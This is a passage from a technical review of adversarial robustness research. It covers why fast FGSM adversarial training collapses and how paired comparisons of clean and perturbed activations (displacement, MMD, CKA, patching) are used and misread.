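w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α going from 0 to 1

At each point, Pan generated new training perturbations and measured the training loss and robust accuracy. For 12 pairs of checkpoints, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path. On the six paths from after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy, and the steepest fall started around α = 0.6 to 0.8. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the average.

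Pan concludes that the weights drift away along directions in which the loss is almost flat, so the training gradient hardly pushes them back. However, a 7.5% change in the loss is more significant than it sounds, because label smoothing keeps the loss high even for perfect predictions. The smoothed labels give the correct class a target probability of about 0.64 and each of the others 0.04, so perfect predictions have a loss of 1.44, while giving every class 10% has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.8, a 7.5% change covers about 16% of the range between these two values.

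Random drift also can't be the full explanation for plain FGSM training. Pan found that the drift keeps a consistent direction and eventually moves the average the same way, which suggests that something in the training favours the collapse.

### Resetting to the average

Pan's reset to the running average triggers when validation accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, but in the first bad epoch of every collapse it was at least 9.6 points below.

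The timing of the reset is critical. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

The reset works only if the average is still robust. Pan therefore combined the reset with a training method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. With plain FGSM training, the reset reached only 38.3%, about the same as selecting the best averaged checkpoint without resets.

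Even in the combined method, there is little direct evidence that the reset helps. The reset triggered in only one of the four main CIFAR-10 runs. Another random seed had led to a collapse without the safeguard, but with it the run finished at 50.4% without any resets, so the reset can't have saved it. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. A trigger based on validation accuracy would also have missed a separate failure, in which accuracy under ten PGD steps stayed at 59.2% on the validation images while accuracy under 50 steps on the test images fell to 25.6%.

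### Loss of gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the collapse through the shape of the loss. FGSM is certain to find the worst perturbation in the box if the input gradient is the same throughout it. They measured how close a network comes to this condition by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

alignment = E[ cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y)) ], with each component of η uniform between −ε and ε

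Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the box and about 0 if the gradients are nearly orthogonal. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch in which training collapsed. If this drop causes FGSM training to fail, preserving alignment should prevent the collapse.

They reproduced the failure in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies across the image. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. On a clean image, its output was negative almost everywhere, so ReLU set it to zero. A little noise made the output positive at nearly half the positions.

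To calculate the effect on alignment in a simplified case, suppose that every position has the same weight and that the filter is active at 20 of 1,000 positions on the clean image and at 500 after the noise, including the original 20. The cosine between the gradients at the clean and noisy images is then 20/√(20 × 500) = 0.2. In the actual network, setting the filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

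Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty proportional to 1 minus the alignment. It prevented the collapse at budgets as large as 32/255 and in training runs of up to 200 epochs. It made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone, because the weight update has to differentiate through an input gradient.

A shorter step also helps, because a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. With training stopped early, a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 36.35% for a step of 8/255. A random start gave 45.60%, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute its benefit to the shorter perturbations it produces on average. But N-FGSM avoids the collapse even though its perturbations are longer, so length can't be the only factor.

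Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified GradAlign and found that they could drop the alignment term because adding noise to the images was enough. This shows that training doesn't have to enforce alignment explicitly, but it doesn't contradict the role of alignment, since noise may preserve it indirectly. The alignment account also doesn't explain why a network that starts with well-aligned gradients loses them.

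### Features that are easy to learn but not robust

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause in the data. They gave each class a fixed, coarse pattern v(y), with a value of +1 or −1 for every pixel, and added a faint copy to each image of that class:

x̃ = x + βv(y)

They then trained networks with FGSM at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, which don't cause a collapse on ordinary CIFAR-10. The outcome depended on the strength of the pattern:

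| Pattern strength | Result |
|---|---|
| β much smaller than ε | The network ignores the pattern, and its robustness is about normal |
| β close to ε | Robust accuracy collapses to zero |
| β much larger than ε | The pattern alone is enough to classify the images robustly |

With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, an attack can weaken the pattern to a quarter of its strength. The pattern is a perfect clue on clean images but unreliable under attack, so a robust network has to combine it with the content of the image.

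To see which clues the networks used, the researchers tested them on images without patterns and on images with the patterns of other classes. An ordinarily trained network relied on the pattern alone, while a PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the image. The FGSM-trained network also used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, and then relied on the pattern alone.

The curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes around an image, rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then stayed stable under PGD training but ended about 100 times higher under FGSM training. A single gradient contains no information about curvature, so FGSM training cannot directly control it.

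Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suspected that the curvature rises because the network has to combine features that interact. To test this, they removed everything in the images that overlapped with the patterns. The curvature then stayed low, and the collapse did not occur for any combination of β and ε they had tried before.

On this account, alignment is lost because combining easy and hard features makes the loss function more curved, which makes FGSM ineffective and allows the network to stop using the hard features. The account might also explain why the weights in Pan's plain FGSM runs drifted in a consistent direction. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) similarly reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features shared between classes.

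If features cause the collapse, changing the data should also prevent it. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy after FGSM training at 8/255 from zero to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% that PGD training reached on the same images. At 16/255, however, accuracy stayed at zero, so fine detail can't be the only cause. Nobody has identified which natural features have the same effect as the artificial patterns. The best evidence that the mechanism extends to real data is that curvature changes in the same way on unaltered CIFAR-10.

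### A separate pathway for the perturbation

Another explanation is that the collapsed network recognises the perturbation and uses it to find the label. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving each image a random label and taking an FGSM step away from that label. In a normal network, the step makes the random label less likely, so the network should predict it less than 10% of the time. The collapsed networks predicted it for up to about 40% of images at 8/255 and more than 90% at 16/255.

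This is strong evidence that the collapsed networks read the label from the attack, as in label leaking. He and colleagues used the same image whichever label they chose, so only the perturbation could have carried information about their choice. In an example with ten different labels, small steps still fooled the network, while steps close to the training budget made it predict whichever label the attack had used.

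They also found a part of the network that this ability depends on. One collapsed ResNet-18 had 75.9% accuracy on clean images, 99.3% under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD. Removing the highest-variance channel of the 64 in the first layer lowered FGSM accuracy to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. In a healthy network, the same removal lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. *Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) also reports that perturbations fool collapsed networks by raising the activations of a few specific channels, rather than by destroying the image's own features.

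Removing the channel did not restore robustness to PGD. Robustness returned only after further training, and then only for some epochs. Pan also attempted a partial repair by restoring the fifth of the weight tensors that had changed most, but this raised robust accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. The ability to extract information from the perturbation may therefore depend on a small part of the network, while the damage to robustness is spread much more widely.

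### Overlapping perturbations and class triggers

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this pathway to a backdoor. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and labelling them with a chosen class. The trained network then predicts that class whenever the trigger appears. A related method adds patterns to all the training images but keeps the correct labels, so the network learns the patterns and performs badly on clean images. Zhao and colleagues see catastrophic overfitting as a weaker version of this second case, with FGSM supplying the patterns.

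Zhao and colleagues' findings seem to conflict. They compared the sign patterns of perturbations between classes, using networks trained at 16/255. In a network that had not collapsed, each class had a distinct distribution of perturbations. After the collapse, the distributions overlapped completely, with a measured distance of 0. Yet they also conclude that these perturbations contain a trigger for each class that works on any image.

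The evidence for triggers is indirect. Adding a term to the training loss that rewards perturbations for differing from the running average for their class prevented the collapse. For one network trained on CIFAR-10 with random starts, final accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack rose from zero to 21.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 80.8% to 73.3%.

They take this as confirmation that the triggers exist, but the extra term could also prevent the collapse in another way, for example by keeping the loss smoother. The printed formula is also incomplete. It compares signs, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so as printed, the term would have no effect on the weights. The code presumably uses a smoother substitute.

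A weak trigger could be compatible with the overlap. Suppose the 3,072 signs in a CIFAR-10 perturbation are random, except that each has a 55% chance of matching a fixed pattern for the class. Two perturbations from the same class then agree on only about 15 more signs than two from different classes. The standard deviation is 28, so the classes would seem to overlap almost completely. But each perturbation would match its class pattern on about 154 more signs than expected by chance, or 5.5 standard deviations, so a network that had learned the pattern could identify the class almost every time. A true distance of zero would rule out even this weak pattern, so this explanation requires the measured zero to result from the limited precision of the comparison.

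The perturbations could also reveal the label without any universal trigger. With two classes, as shown earlier, the steps for the two labels at a given image are opposites, +εs(x) and −εs(x), where s(x) is a pattern of signs. If s(x) varies so much that every pattern is as common as its opposite, the perturbations for the two classes have the same distribution. But a network that can infer s(x) from the image could still tell which step the attack took, and therefore the label.

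The random-label test by He and colleagues can't distinguish between these possibilities because it changes the label but keeps the image. The low gradient alignment after a collapse fits the image-specific version, because it means the gradient changes greatly even between nearby points. Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations within a class are less similar under FGSM training than under PGD training, which fits the image-specific version too.

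A direct test would add the average perturbation for a class to new images and check whether the collapsed network predicts that class. Zhao and colleagues leave it to future work to extract the triggers and use them to cause a collapse deliberately. They also say that the class-specific part is only a marginal share of the perturbations in one of the two training methods they studied. Universal triggers therefore remain a hypothesis, whereas He and colleagues showed directly that the label is readable.

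### Remedies borrowed from backdoor defence

If a collapsed network resembles one with a backdoor, defences against backdoors, such as fine-tuning on clean images, should help. After one epoch of fine-tuning, adversarial training stayed stable in all three runs with random starts, although Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return.

They also found that collapsed networks have some unusually large weights, and designed a penalty to prevent them. For a weight w in a layer whose average absolute weight is m, the penalty is approximately

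exp(|w − m|/m − 10) · |w − m|

The exponential factor is about 0.0001 when w differs from m by m, and 1 when it differs by 10m. The penalty therefore has little effect on typical weights but grows quickly for extreme ones. At a budget of 16/255, the penalty prevented the collapse in all three runs and gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 15.7%, compared with zero for the same training without it. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights did not prevent the collapse. GradAlign also collapsed in all three runs, although it had worked at the same budget in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments.

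If the backdoor account is right, a remedy for catastrophic overfitting should also protect a network from training images with deliberately added class patterns. With patterns of up to 6/255, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 10.1%, no better than guessing, while training with the weight penalty gave 86.5%. With patterns of up to 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 46.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network can link stronger patterns to the labels without extreme weights.

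### Changing the length of the step

Teymourian and colleagues blame the fixed length of the training step. A network can lower its loss at the one distance where training examples lie and leave it high at shorter distances, which they call epsilon overfitting. SORA, their training method, sets the length using the ratio

r = (sign(g) · g′) / ‖g‖₁

where g is the gradient before the step and g′ the gradient after it. The ratio is 1 if the slope along the step hasn't changed and 0 if the slope has vanished. The maximum step length for the next batch is then

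α* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − r))

with r averaged over recent batches. If r reaches 1, the method uses 2ε. For a budget of 8/255, α* is about 5/255 when r is 0, and it reaches its upper limit of 16/255 once r exceeds 0.68. Each pixel value gets its own random step length between 0 and α*.

On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its upper limit for almost all of training, so the adjustment did little. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images, where α* kept changing. Removing the adjustment there lowered accuracy under ten PGD steps from 45.6% to 17.2%.

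Remedies that work on ordinary photographs did poorly on the same dataset, PathMNIST. N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.9%, compared with 35.5% for SORA. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the earlier methods, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without greatly reducing performance on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

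## Comparing clean inputs with their perturbed counterparts inside the network

To find out what an attack does inside a network, researchers pass an image and its perturbed counterpart through the network and compare the activations at each layer. Such comparisons have led to a claim that ranking defences by accuracy gives the opposite order to ranking them by the stability of their representations. Whether this holds depends heavily on which attacks one compares.

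### The paired design

Write h(x) for the representation of an image x at some layer. The basic quantity is the difference between the two members of a pair:

Δ = h(x′) − h(x)

The clean and perturbed inputs pass through the same weights, with random components such as dropout switched off, so the perturbation is the only source of difference between their activations. Two unrelated photographs of dogs would also produce different activations, but breed, pose and lighting would all contribute to the difference. Some studies keep the whole difference. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, subtracts clean activations from perturbed ones at each location to make a map for every layer. Most studies reduce the difference to one number per layer.

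Comparing networks with each other is harder because a white-box attack uses each network's own gradient. Two networks therefore receive different perturbed images even when the clean images and the perturbation budget are the same, and the results depend on both the network and the attack made on it. Sending one fixed set of perturbed images through every network would avoid this, but those images would usually do the most damage to the network used to generate them.

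### Four measures of change

Normalised displacement is the average distance between the members of a pair, divided by the typical distance between two clean images:

d = mean_i ‖h(x′_i) − h(x_i)‖₂ / median_{i,j} ‖h(x_i) − h(x_j)‖₂

The division is necessary because the scale of activations differs between networks. Doubling every activation in a layer and halving the weights applied to them would double all the distances without changing any predictions. The measure ignores the direction of the movement, although movement in many directions has no effect on the class scores.

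Nearest-neighbour recovery is the share of perturbed images whose own clean counterpart is among their k nearest clean images. It doesn't depend on scale, but it can't distinguish small displacements from one another, because recovery is 100% as long as every perturbed image stays closer to its counterpart than to any other clean image.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) ignores the pairing and compares the two clouds of points as a whole. It uses a similarity function, usually k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance:

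MMD² = mean k(clean, clean) + mean k(perturbed, perturbed) − 2 · mean k(clean, perturbed)

If the two sets of points coincide, the three terms of MMD² cancel. To estimate how unusual a given value is, a permutation test pools all the points and assigns the labels "clean" and "perturbed" at random many times. The p-value is the share of these random assignments with an MMD² at least as large as the real one.

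The standard permutation test is poorly suited to paired data. A perturbed image usually lies much closer to its clean counterpart than to any other image, so the clean and perturbed sets match each other better than two random halves of the pooled data do. The p-value can therefore be close to 1 even though every image has moved. It falls only once the movement exceeds the difference expected between two separate samples of images. Swapping labels only within pairs would make the test more sensitive.

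Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the images are arranged relative to one another. Put the clean representations in the rows of a matrix X and the perturbed ones in the same order in Y, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between two tables of image-to-image similarities, with values from 0 to 1. Unlike displacement, CKA can compare layers of different widths or from different networks.

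*POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget training data, proves that CKA stays the same if the representations all rotate together or grow by the same factor. This helps when comparing networks that arrange the same information along different axes. Within one network, however, CKA can miss damage, because the weights that compute the class scores don't rotate with the representations. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore reports both CKA and the cosine similarity of individual pairs.

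### An example with three images

Suppose that three clean images have the two-dimensional representations A = (0, 0), B = (6, 0) and C = (0, 8). The distances between them are 6, 8 and 10, so the median is 8. Consider three possible perturbations:

- One image moves far: A goes to (1, 0), B to (6, 1) and C to (0, 2). The displacements are 1, 1 and 6, with a mean of 2.67.
- All three images move up by 2.67.
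- A and B exchange places, and C stays where it is.

| Perturbation | Normalised displacement | Recovery (k = 1) | MMD² | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image moves far | 0.33 | 2 of 3 | above 0 | 0.80 |
| All move together | 0.33 | 3 of 3 | above 0 | 1 |
| Two exchange places | 0.50 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.85 |

The first two perturbations produce the same displacement, but only one of them brings an image closer to a different image than to its own counterpart. Shifting all the points by the same vector does not affect CKA, because centring removes the shift, but it could change many predictions if the shift pointed towards one class. The exchange leaves MMD² at zero because the set of points is unchanged.

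### Forty-eight networks on MNIST

Ismalej and colleagues applied all of these measures except CKA to the small digit classifiers introduced in the first section. They trained each network for 50 epochs on the same 1,000 images. Three networks were trained only on clean images, and the other 45 with three kinds of adversarial training at five budgets, using three random seeds for each combination.

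All three training attacks take a single step from the image. They are the sign step and the two scaled-gradient steps described earlier, one with a fixed Euclidean length and one whose largest entry equals ε. The networks trained on them are called sign-trained, Euclidean-trained and max-trained, respectively. Budgets ranged from 2/255 to 32/255 for the sign and max-scaled steps, and from 0.125 to 2 for the Euclidean step.

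After training, they attacked every network with all three steps at its own training budget. They recorded the penultimate layer's 64 activations for 1,000 clean test images and their perturbed counterparts, and compressed the two sets into three dimensions with M-PHATE. This method links similar points in a graph and places them so that their distances reflect how easily a random walk gets from one to another. The main results come from this embedding.

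The main result is that accuracy and representation stability "can rank the same defenses in opposite ways". The max-trained networks lost the least accuracy under the attack they had trained on, but had the least stable representations. At the largest budget, their displacement averaged 0.233 over the three attacks, and only 30% of perturbed images had their clean counterpart among their ten nearest clean neighbours. The sign-trained networks had the smallest displacement and the highest share of such images.

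In an earlier talk, *Geometry of Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej (2025) concluded from this pattern that accuracy alone does not reliably measure robustness, and left the cause of the contradiction to future work. The tables published in 2026 are detailed enough to find the cause.

### Different attacks, different rankings

The accuracy ranking uses each network's own training attack, whereas the geometric ranking averages over all three attacks. Accuracy can be averaged over the same three attacks. These are the percentage points of accuracy that each kind of network lost at the largest budget:

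| Training | Sign step | Euclidean-scaled | Max-scaled | Average | Own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.6 | 80.1 | 38.0 | 67.9 | – |
| Sign-trained | 32.6 | 47.0 | 10.2 | 29.9 | 32.6 |
| Euclidean-trained | 41.2 | 39.8 | 13.9 | 31.6 | 39.8 |
| Max-trained | 72.1 | 66.6 | 17.3 | 52.0 | 17.3 |

On average, the max-trained networks lost far more accuracy than the other two adversarially trained groups, which agrees with the geometric ranking. They also lost the most under the max-scaled attack, which they had trained on. They had appeared to lead because the other networks were scored on harder attacks. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of measurement agree when the networks face the same attacks, and that equal values of ε had made some attacks harder than others.

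Even when each network faces its own attack, the sign-trained networks rank ahead of the Euclidean-trained ones on both accuracy and displacement. The two rankings differ only in where the max-trained networks fall.

The max-trained networks also do better on geometry when each network is tested only with its own attack. At the largest budget, their displacement was 0.133, compared with 0.206 for the sign-trained networks. In the original 64 dimensions, at ε = 16/255, the displacements were 0.072 and 0.145. The apparent conflict between accuracy and geometry therefore comes mostly from the difference between attacks.

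The sizes of the perturbations confirm this. At the largest budget, their average Euclidean lengths were 2.63 for the sign step, 1.50 for the Euclidean-scaled gradient and 0.64 for the max-scaled gradient. The sign step is the longest because it moves every pixel by the full ε unless clipping prevents it.

The Euclidean-scaled and max-scaled attacks move each image in the same direction and differ only in how far, apart from the effects of clipping. Results from different budgets can therefore serve as a comparison at roughly equal length:

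| Training and test attack | Budget | Average length | Accuracy lost | Loss per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-scaled | 16/255 | 0.32 | 8.9 points | 27 |
| Euclidean-scaled | 0.5 | 0.38 | 11.2 points | 29 |
| Max-scaled | 32/255 | 0.64 | 17.3 points | 27 |
| Euclidean-scaled | 1 | 0.76 | 22.0 points | 29 |

When perturbations are similar in length, the two defences perform almost equally well on their own attacks. This suggests that max-scaled training looked weak on the common attacks mainly because, at the same budget level, its training perturbations were less than half as long as those of Euclidean-scaled training.

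Attacks of equal Euclidean length can differ in strength. The 23.2-point loss mentioned in the first section came from a sign step with an average length of 0.67, while a max-scaled step of length 0.64 caused a loss of 38.0 points in the same networks. The linear approximation predicts this for steps of equal Euclidean length. Another option is to match the effect. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of networks used as models of the brain, raises the budget for each network until the response reaches a set size. It then compares the budgets, which were larger for the robust networks.

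### The disagreement that remains

Accuracy and displacement still give different estimates of how much a defence helps. Under the sign step at the largest budget, networks trained on clean images had a displacement of 0.414. Sign training lowered this to 0.206 and max-scaled training to 0.300, so max-scaled training achieved 55% of sign training's reduction in displacement. But it reduced the loss of accuracy by only 13.5 points, 25% of the 53.0-point reduction from sign training.

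This kind of disagreement is expected because accuracy depends on whether a representation crosses a boundary. If an image's representation moves half as far as before but still ends up on the wrong side, the error remains. Accuracy can also fall when two measures of the representations show almost no effect. Under the sign step at 4/255, the networks trained on clean images lost 8.7 points of accuracy, but in the original 64 dimensions every perturbed image still had its clean counterpart among its ten nearest neighbours, and the average p-value of the MMD test was 0.92.

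Ranking networks by how much accuracy they lose under attack can also favor those with lower clean accuracy. At the largest budget, sign training had lowered clean accuracy to 85.9%, compared with 89.7% for Euclidean-scaled training. But the Euclidean-trained networks were slightly more accurate under attack, averaging 58.1% across the three attacks, compared with 55.9% for the sign-trained networks.

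Ismalej and colleagues present geometry as a benchmark that doesn't depend on the attack. But at the largest budget, the displacement of the max-trained networks ranged from 0.133 to 0.300 depending on the attack, so the average depends on which attacks are included. Ismalej and colleagues also suggest detecting perturbed inputs by their geometric shift. But a deployed system receives an image without its clean counterpart, so it couldn't measure the displacement between their representations.

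### Raw activations and the embedding

Some of the instability in these results comes from compressing 64 dimensions into three. Networks trained on clean images had these recovery rates under the sign step:

| Budget ε | Recovery in 64 dimensions | Recovery in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 78.3% |
| 16/255 | 87.4% | 24.7% |

At 16/255, most perturbed images were still near their counterparts in the layer itself, but only a quarter were near them in the embedding. Fitting 2,000 points into three dimensions puts many unrelated images close together, and these can displace the counterpart from the ten nearest neighbors.

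The embedding can also change which defence looks best. At the largest budget, under the Euclidean-scaled attack, the max-trained networks had the lowest MMD² in the original activations (0.0065, compared with 0.0072 for the Euclidean-trained networks and 0.0089 for the sign-trained ones). In the embedding, they had the highest, at 0.0140, compared with 0.0076 for both other groups.

M-PHATE also uses the pairing when it places the points. It links each clean image to its perturbed counterpart with a weight of exp(−(dᵢ/σ)²), where dᵢ is the distance between them and σ is the average of these distances. A pair at the average distance gets a weight of 0.37 whether the perturbation moved the images a little or a lot, so the weights partly adjust to the size of the effect under study. Measuring distances in the original layer avoids this problem, and the layer in this experiment had only 64 dimensions.

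The embedding is better justified as a way to show how the network changes during training. Ismalej and colleagues also embedded the activations from all 50 epochs. Judging by eye, they found that the first hidden layer changed more smoothly than the second, especially with adversarial training at large budgets.

### Following the perturbation through the layers

The penultimate layer shows the end of a process that starts at the pixels. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) followed it through Inception v3, measuring displacement at each layer relative to the size of the clean activations:

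E = ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

The study averaged this over 30 adversarial images and used images with Gaussian noise as a baseline. Without a baseline, growth from layer to layer could mean only that the network amplifies every change. By the top layer, the adversarial perturbation was much larger than the noise.

The same measurement explained why one denoiser, a network trained to remove the perturbation before classification, failed. It had reduced the average pixel change from 0.044 to 0.016 at a budget of 16/255, but accuracy stayed at about 14%. The classifier had amplified the remaining perturbation until, at the top layer, it was nearly as large as it would have been without the denoiser. A second denoiser, trained to make the class scores match those of the clean image, raised accuracy to 69.2%, although its output was further from the clean image in pixels than the attacked image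 was. The attacker in these tests did not take the denoisers into account, so the 69.2% doesn't measure robustness to an attack on the whole system.

Whether a perturbation appears to grow can depend on the distance measure. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) found amplification in the convolutional layers using cosine distance, which depends only on direction, but not using normalised Euclidean distance. Comparing networks is also difficult. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows activations appearing in parts of an attacked image with no relevant content, but calls it "nontrivial" to compare the amount of such noise between architectures or training methods.

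### Comparing layers with CKA

CKA avoids some of these difficulties, and studies that use it find a clear difference between ordinary and adversarial training. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compared every pair of layers on clean and adversarial images. The two sets of representations differed markedly in ordinarily trained networks but were very similar in adversarially trained ones, whether or not those networks had learned from labels.

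A high CKA is weaker evidence than it looks, because the images themselves contribute to it. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) uses a corrected version of CKA, after earlier work found misleadingly high values even between two random networks. The problem is probably greater for pairs of clean and perturbed images, because their pixels are almost identical. Two images that resemble each other before the attack still do afterwards, whatever the network has learned.

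Standard CKA can also overlook small-scale differences. Similarities between distant images, such as those of different classes, can dominate the score even if the arrangement within each class has changed. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) addresses this by comparing how layers represent small variations of each image. By this measure, representations in different architectures became more similar as the budget used in adversarial training grew.

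Similar representations don't guarantee similar predictions. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared robust networks with each other using measures that compare whole sets of images. Contrary to expectation, the networks' representations were more similar on images where their predictions disagreed than on images where they agreed. Other similarity measures supported the CKA results.

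### Giving one image the representation of another

Most attacks change the class scores and alter the hidden layers only as a side effect. An attacker can also aim at a hidden layer directly. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image x and an unrelated guide image x_g, and looked for the perturbed source image that solves

minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x_g)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

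The experiment used a perturbation budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale and the L-BFGS optimiser described in the first section. The target layer was the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, with 4,096 units. On average, the perturbation reduced the distance to the guide image's representation to 12% of its original value. In 100 random pairs, the network never assigned the perturbed image to the source's class and assigned it to the guide's class 95 times, although the objective contains no labels. In 71% of cases, the perturbed image had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as the guide.

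The perturbed images' representations looked like ordinary members of the guide's neighbourhood. Misclassified images made by the usual attack on the labels fit less well among the representations around them. An attack that moves representations towards those of guide images could therefore swap the representations of many test images while leaving the overall cloud almost unchanged, as with A and B in the earlier example. MMD would be small even though displacement was large and neighbour recovery was close to zero.

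Sabour and colleagues also used the attack to test the linear explanation of adversarial examples. They optimised against a linear approximation of the network at the source image. The resulting images stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide, so a linear approximation doesn't explain this attack. A single sign step aimed at the guide's representation also produced representations that fit less well into the guide's neighbourhood.

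The attack also works on untrained networks. In a control experiment, it reduced the distance to 12% on a CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights and to 26% on one with ordinary random weights. Moving one representation onto another is therefore not evidence that a network has learned fragile features. The attack was also less reliable on small images. For many MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, it needed a budget so large that traces of the guide became visible.

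*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) generalises the target to any chosen vector of activations. Its method uses the gradient of the distance to that vector to perturb the input, either in one step whose length is found by search or in repeated steps.

An attacker may instead want to destroy the original representation without imitating another. Ganeshan and colleagues showed why this is a separate goal by reconstructing images from their deep activations. After repeated steps towards the least likely class, the reconstruction still closely resembled the clean image. Their own attack works at every layer, weakening activations above the average at each location, which they take as support for the current answer, and strengthening the rest. They measured the cosine distance between clean and attacked representations just before the class scores. On ResNet-152, it was 0.81 for this attack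 and 0.37 to 0.60 for three attacks on the output. The gap was much smaller on Inception v3, with 0.55 for their attack and 0.41 to 0.51 for the others.

A defender can also train a network to reduce these distances. Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, inserted small denoising networks between the layers and trained them to turn a perturbed image's activations back into those of its clean counterpart. On MNIST, adding this paired loss term raised accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 from 96.5% to 98.0%. However, they also found that plain adversarial training reached 99.2% with a different activation function, so the comparison is weak evidence for the value of the paired term. Once training minimises the distance between pairs, a small distance is no longer independent evidence of robustness.

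### Sensitivity maps on clean and attacked images

Paired comparisons can also use maps of which parts of an image most affect the prediction. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, calculate such maps from the gradients of all the class probabilities:

F(x) = Σ_k p_k g_k g_kᵀ, where g_k = ∇ₓ log p_k

A small change δ to the input x changes the predicted probabilities by about ½ δᵀF(x)δ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The predictions are most sensitive to changes along the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues, and the map is the part of the image that lies along these eigenvectors. Sengupta and Anastasio correlated the map of each clean image with that of its FGSM counterpart. On retinal scans and chest X-rays, the average correlation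 was close to zero, lower than for any of the other explanation methods they tested.

The near-zero average could mean that the attack completely changes which directions matter, or that it reverses the sign of the map for about half the images. The X-ray task has two classes, so F has a single sensitive direction u, and the map is (u·x)u. In a linear model, u is the same for every image, but the attack can still change the sign of u·x, which negates the map and gives a correlation of −1. If this happened for half the images and the rest kept a correlation of +1, the average would be zero even though u never changed. The absolute cosine between the sensitive directions for the clean and perturbed inputs would distinguish the two cases. Sengupta and Anastasio warn that a low correlation indicates sensitivity to the attack and isn't evidence that a map shows what caused the prediction.

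*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses sensitivity maps to compare defences. For networks that clean an image before classification, it adds small random changes to the input and marks each location of the output as stable or still dependent on the changes. Defences of the same family tended to share sensitive regions. One attack might work on several defences in these regions, though only a transfer test can show that it does.

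### From displacement to cause

Researchers need an intervention, such as activation patching, to test whether the layer with the largest displacement is where the network goes wrong. They run the network on the perturbed input, replace the activations at one layer with those from the clean input, and check whether the correct answer returns.

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) compared how far each layer of a language model moves under perturbation with how much patching that layer helps. They used typing errors and similar corruptions and did not search for worst-case perturbations. They measured movement as one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's clean and perturbed representations. In the two models where patching worked reliably enough for the main analysis, patching tended to help less in layers that moved more, with correlations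 between −0.72 and −0.88. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent measurements, so its exact size is uncertain.

They also found that a model can be more robust even when its representations move further. In a test with three further kinds of typing error, representations at the last layer of Llama-3-8B moved about four times as far as those of Phi-3.5, a smaller model. But Llama still correctly answered 87–90% of the questions it had got right without the errors, while Phi-3.5 did so for 60–72% of its own.

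## What relabelled examples and robust networks show about learned features

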